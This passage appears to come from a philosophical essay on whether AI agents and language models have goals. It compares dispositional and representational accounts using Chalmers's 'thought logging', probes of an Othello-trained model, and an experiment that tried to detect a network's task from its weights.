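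The dispositionalist seems right that the two agents have the same goals in the everyday sense, which is mainly about what they will do. But nobody can observe an agent in every situation, and its internal structure is often the best evidence of what it would do in the rest. Someone who had seen both agents only in the usual mazes would expect them to act alike under a yellow lamp, and finding the slot would correct that mistake. Even a dispositionalist therefore has a reason to care whether an edited state represents a goal or is only a lever on behavior.

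### Chalmers on information and use

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Like Harding, he distinguishes the information a state carries from how the system uses it. He says that if amplifying a unit makes a system seek out cats, that is "some evidence" that the unit represents cats. This is evidence about use, but Chalmers notes that theories of content increasingly appeal to information as well.

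Evidence that a unit represents cats does not show whether the representation is part of a belief, a goal or some other attitude. Chalmers points out that a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is an earthquake, even though both represent an earthquake.

Chalmers does not require goals to be sentence-like or even mental states. He allows that a thermostat has, in a generalised sense, the goal of reaching 70 degrees. He also says that a network's activations would encode the attitudes that are currently active, while its weights would encode those it has but is not using. So if a search through the activations finds no goal, the agent may still have one.

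His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". He suggests an extended version could also record the mechanisms behind each attitude. Under a red lamp, the slot agent and the list agent might both have the entry "Goal: reach the red ball", with different mechanisms recorded beside it. This seems a sensible way to separate the two claims.

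### Language models with representations but uncertain goals

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations, and separately whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models have representations. One of their main examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed its moves as expected. They take the edits as evidence that the representations help to cause the model's behaviour, but not as enough to show that the model has desires.

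They consider it an open question whether language models have the necessary dispositions. Agents that write software can break a task into steps, test their code and revise a failed plan, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of goals. But a user's prompt sets the agent's task, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training and instructions may leave the agent with a mix of competing tendencies. The objection about memory would not apply to an agent that kept records between sessions. The fact that the goal came from a user doesn't seem decisive either, since employees can genuinely adopt goals their employers give them.

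Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each session creates a new agent with its own goals. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. A dispositionalist would have to test whether either description predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model. That may be too optimistic, because researchers have often found states they could read but whose role in behaviour remained unclear.

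### Why one goal may have no common internal form

Rajcic and Søgaard compare behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness. The behavioural definition they examine resembles a mathematical version of Dennett's strategy. A decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. The slot agent and the list agent would get the same score on this definition. Researchers who take a mechanistic approach look for traces of goals inside the network, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means.

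To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt, but neither kind did better than chance. They concluded that networks do not directly encode goals.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. In a network with hidden units, swapping two of them along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing what the network does, so a probe that reads the raw weights can easily miss what two networks have in common. Sorting data into classes is also a very limited example of having a goal. And a redirection experiment requires a goal state in only one network, so the edit to channel 55 could have retargeted a goal in the maze mouse even if no other network used a similar channel.

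Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on real mice which, as they read it, found that the animals represent their progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Someone who relied on redirection could mistake such a state for a goal. Editing it might make a mouse skip to a later step and head somewhere new, as may have happened with the agent that collected keys, but the mouse would still be working towards the same outcome.
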